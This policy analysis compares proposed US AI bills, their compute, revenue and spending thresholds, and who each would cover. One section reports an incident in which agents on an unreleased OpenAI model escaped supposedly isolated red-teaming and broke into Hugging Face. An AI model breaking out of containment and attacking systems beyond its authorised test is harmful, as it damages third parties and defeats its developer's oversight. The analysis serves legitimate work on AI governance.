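The Kill Switch Act's cost test is, roughly estimated, somewhat lower than FRONTIER's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If it rents for $2 to $4 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million to $280 million. The largest Chinese training runs so far, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost only $28 million to $56 million at the same prices, so both tests would probably miss them. A dollar threshold also exempts larger training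 runs as computing gets cheaper, much as a fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models as training becomes more efficient.

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test could exclude even some of the best American models, depending on what counts as one system. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the law treated each model as a separate system and measured revenue by calendar year, DHS could not have ordered Fable 5's shutdown until 2027, by which time Anthropic might have replaced it. Congress could fix this by defining "system" as a whole product line, such as Claude. It could also drop the revenue test for new models, since a model can be dangerous before it has earned any revenue.

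### Regulating large companies instead of models

The revenue and spending tests reflect a broader argument that the Carnegie Endowment made in 2025. It proposed regulating how large AI developers operate, instead of deciding model by model which ones are dangerous. The law could identify these developers by, for instance, how much they spend on AI research. A compute threshold can go out of date within a year or two, while a company that spends billions on frontier research is likely to remain important whatever methods it uses. A rule that begins when a particular model goes on sale would also miss dangers that come from the company's conduct, such as poor protection against theft or careless use of an unreleased model by its own staff.

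Regulating only large companies spares universities and startups, and a regulator can usually check a company's size in its accounts. FRONTIER's forerunner, a discussion draft of June 2026, reserved its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would cover. A small agency could supervise that group closely.

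Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about FRONTIER, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a startup that was worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words. Such a company can spend heavily on research for years while earning almost nothing. Anthropic's draft handles this case better than the Kill Switch Act because it counts high research spending as an alternative to high revenue. FRONTIER may handle it too, since its audit requirements depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

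The stronger objection is that a size test exempts small or foreign developers with very capable models. Suppose an American company with 40 employees and $20 million a year in consulting revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for roughly $40 million to $80 million, and publishes the weights. The model would fall below FRONTIER's compute threshold and both of the Kill Switch Act's tests, and the company would be far too small to be covered by Anthropic's draft. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, because its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

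Frontier training costs so much that a small company is unlikely to have the world's most capable model today. Company size is therefore a sensible basis for security rules and audits, which are expensive and matter most where the best models are. But open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on some measures, and a small company that publishes its weights can put dangerous abilities in many more hands than a large one that keeps its model closed. For decisions about publishing weights, the law should also consider what the model can do. It could let a regulator designate a small developer whose model performed well enough on dangerous tasks, as the European Commission can.

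A large foreign company such as Alibaba might exceed any revenue threshold, but an American regulator could not easily check its accounts or enter its offices. A foreign startup such as Moonshot might fall below the threshold even with one of the world's best open models. Congress would also have to decide whether to count the revenue of parent companies and subsidiaries. If it did not, a large company could stay below the threshold by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

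### Six actors under the proposals

The next table shows how the six proposals apply to different parts of the AI ecosystem. "Unclear" means the answer depends on a definition or threshold that the sponsors' summaries and the published accounts do not specify.

| | MONITOR | SAFE | FRONTIER (July) | Kill Switch | Charter framework | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for systems it offers to others | Yes | Yes |
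| Small US developer publishing weights | Unclear | Unclear | Only above 10²⁶ | No | Probably | No |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Unclear | Unclear | On paper, above 10²⁶ | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cloud host | Unclear | Unclear | Not for hosting alone | Possibly | Unclear | Probably not |
| Company that fine-tunes a model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
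| Criminal group | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice | Not in practice |

All six bills would cover a large American developer such as OpenAI, and officials could make it comply. The Kill Switch Act sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that earns $20 billion a year would bring in enough to cover even the higher daily penalty in about nine hours. The threat of criminal charges, which FRONTIER includes, might persuade executives more.

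A large developer that publishes weights would find it harder to obey a shutdown order. If Meta earned $500 million from a model on its own servers and also published the weights, it could switch off the servers but not the downloaded copies. DHS might accept that as the best Meta could do, or it might conclude that Meta had failed to keep the required ability to shut the system down. In the second case, the Act would effectively forbid publishing the weights. Congress should decide this openly, because the Act could otherwise restrict open models without debate.

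FRONTIER's definition of a developer is broad enough to include foreign companies, since it covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. Moonshot could meet the commerce requirement by selling to Americans. But Kimi K3 probably took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would not count as a frontier model. MONITOR's effect on Moonshot would depend largely on what counts as a release. If a file posted in Beijing counts once Americans can download it, Moonshot would need approval it has no reason to seek. The practical question would then be whether American hosts could offer an unapproved model.

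Cloud companies might fall under the Kill Switch Act as operators. Amazon, for example, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Suppose a model's developer earns $400 million from it in a year and a cloud company earns another $300 million. Together they earn $700 million from the model, but neither company meets the $500 million threshold alone. The law would have to add the two amounts together or name one company as responsible for the switch.

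Companies that adapt models get little attention in the bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that FRONTIER puts the lightest requirements on companies that only use AI tools from other developers. That clearly covers a bank that rents a chatbot, but it is less clear how the bill treats a company that fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations. Such a company may not have "trained" a frontier model in the law's sense, and Trahan's summary does not define a substantial modification. Removing a model's safeguards with ten examples might count as one if the test is the effect on the model's behavior, but not if the test is the amount of computation.

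Jayapal's framework sets no minimum company size for its federal charters. If "AI company" includes businesses that adapt existing models, a three-person firm that fine-tunes a model for dentists could need a charter, and the new authority would face thousands of applications. If the term includes only companies that train models from scratch, the framework does not cover businesses that adapt existing models.

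No criminal group would apply for a charter or keep a kill switch for the government, so the proposals could affect criminals only through the companies that supply their models.

### The Hugging Face breach and models inside the developer

The objection that licensing leaves gaps in coverage usually concerns people outside the licensed companies, but a July 2026 incident at OpenAI exposed a gap inside a developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when its agents, running on a model it had not released, broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

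Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but the Act might not have applied to that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Act covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not offered this model to anyone. The Act also defines a covered incident as one that occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

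DHS could reasonably argue that the incident left the structured test when the agents entered the network of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. But that argument would address only the exclusion for tests. DHS would also need to show that the unreleased model was part of a product OpenAI already sold, because OpenAI did not offer the model itself to others.

The exclusion for tests makes sense because developers ask models to attack simulated networks. If each success counted as an incident, DHS would receive reports of harmless events and companies might test less. The exclusion could end when a model affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The requirement that a company offer the system to others is harder to defend, because a developer usually has its most capable models before anyone else and may use them internally for months.

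The other proposals would have treated the breach differently:

- MONITOR's approval requirement would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing the model.
- FRONTIER covers a developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, whether or not it sells the result. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, and companies must report within 72 hours. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, if the model exceeded the compute threshold. Suspending development would have required an imminent catastrophic risk, which the breach may not have shown.
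- SAFE would have required tests before internal use, with government evaluators inside the company.
- Anthropic's draft lists a model's evasion of its developer's controls as a source of risk, and the government could block a model's use as well as its release. But the expected harm would still have had to exceed $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

SAFE comes closest to covering the danger, but requiring more tests of hacking ability without rules for running them securely could cause more breaches. The Hugging Face breach happened during the kind of test that an evaluator would want to run. Jayapal's isolated government facilities are a useful idea if they are as isolated as she intends, but OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated.

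Reporting duties are also limited because a company can report only what it has noticed. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. A 72-hour deadline starting from that finding would not have helped Hugging Face during the attack. Evaluators with access to a company's internal logs might notice sooner, which is an argument for the embedded evaluators in SAFE and in Amodei's outline.

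Pressure to cover internal use is growing. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". SAFE would go further by letting CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Customers never see this work, so officials would have to rely on evaluators inside the company to enforce such a limit.

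Existing law covers part of this gap. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. A lawsuit can punish a company and may make others more careful, but it comes after the damage and does little to establish which precautions would have been enough.

### Whether Congress will act

The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need support from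 about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

SAFE is the only one of the three Commerce bills with a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision of FRONTIER. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive. Bills that do not pass by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If that happens to the Kill Switch Act, Lieu could at least rewrite the parts that may leave out the Hugging Face breach.

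Even if Congress votes quickly, coverage might be delayed. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag holds, open models will have surpassed today's best closed models by then. SAFE could still cover the newest closed models in 2028, but the abilities that worry its sponsors now would already be available for download.

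States may fill some of the gap. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in place. California's governor has recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit how much computing power a company devotes to AI research done by AI systems. Wiblin thinks California could act before Congress, and that the leading companies could not move their researchers out of the state in a few months. That constraint does not apply to Moonshot, whose researchers are already outside California.
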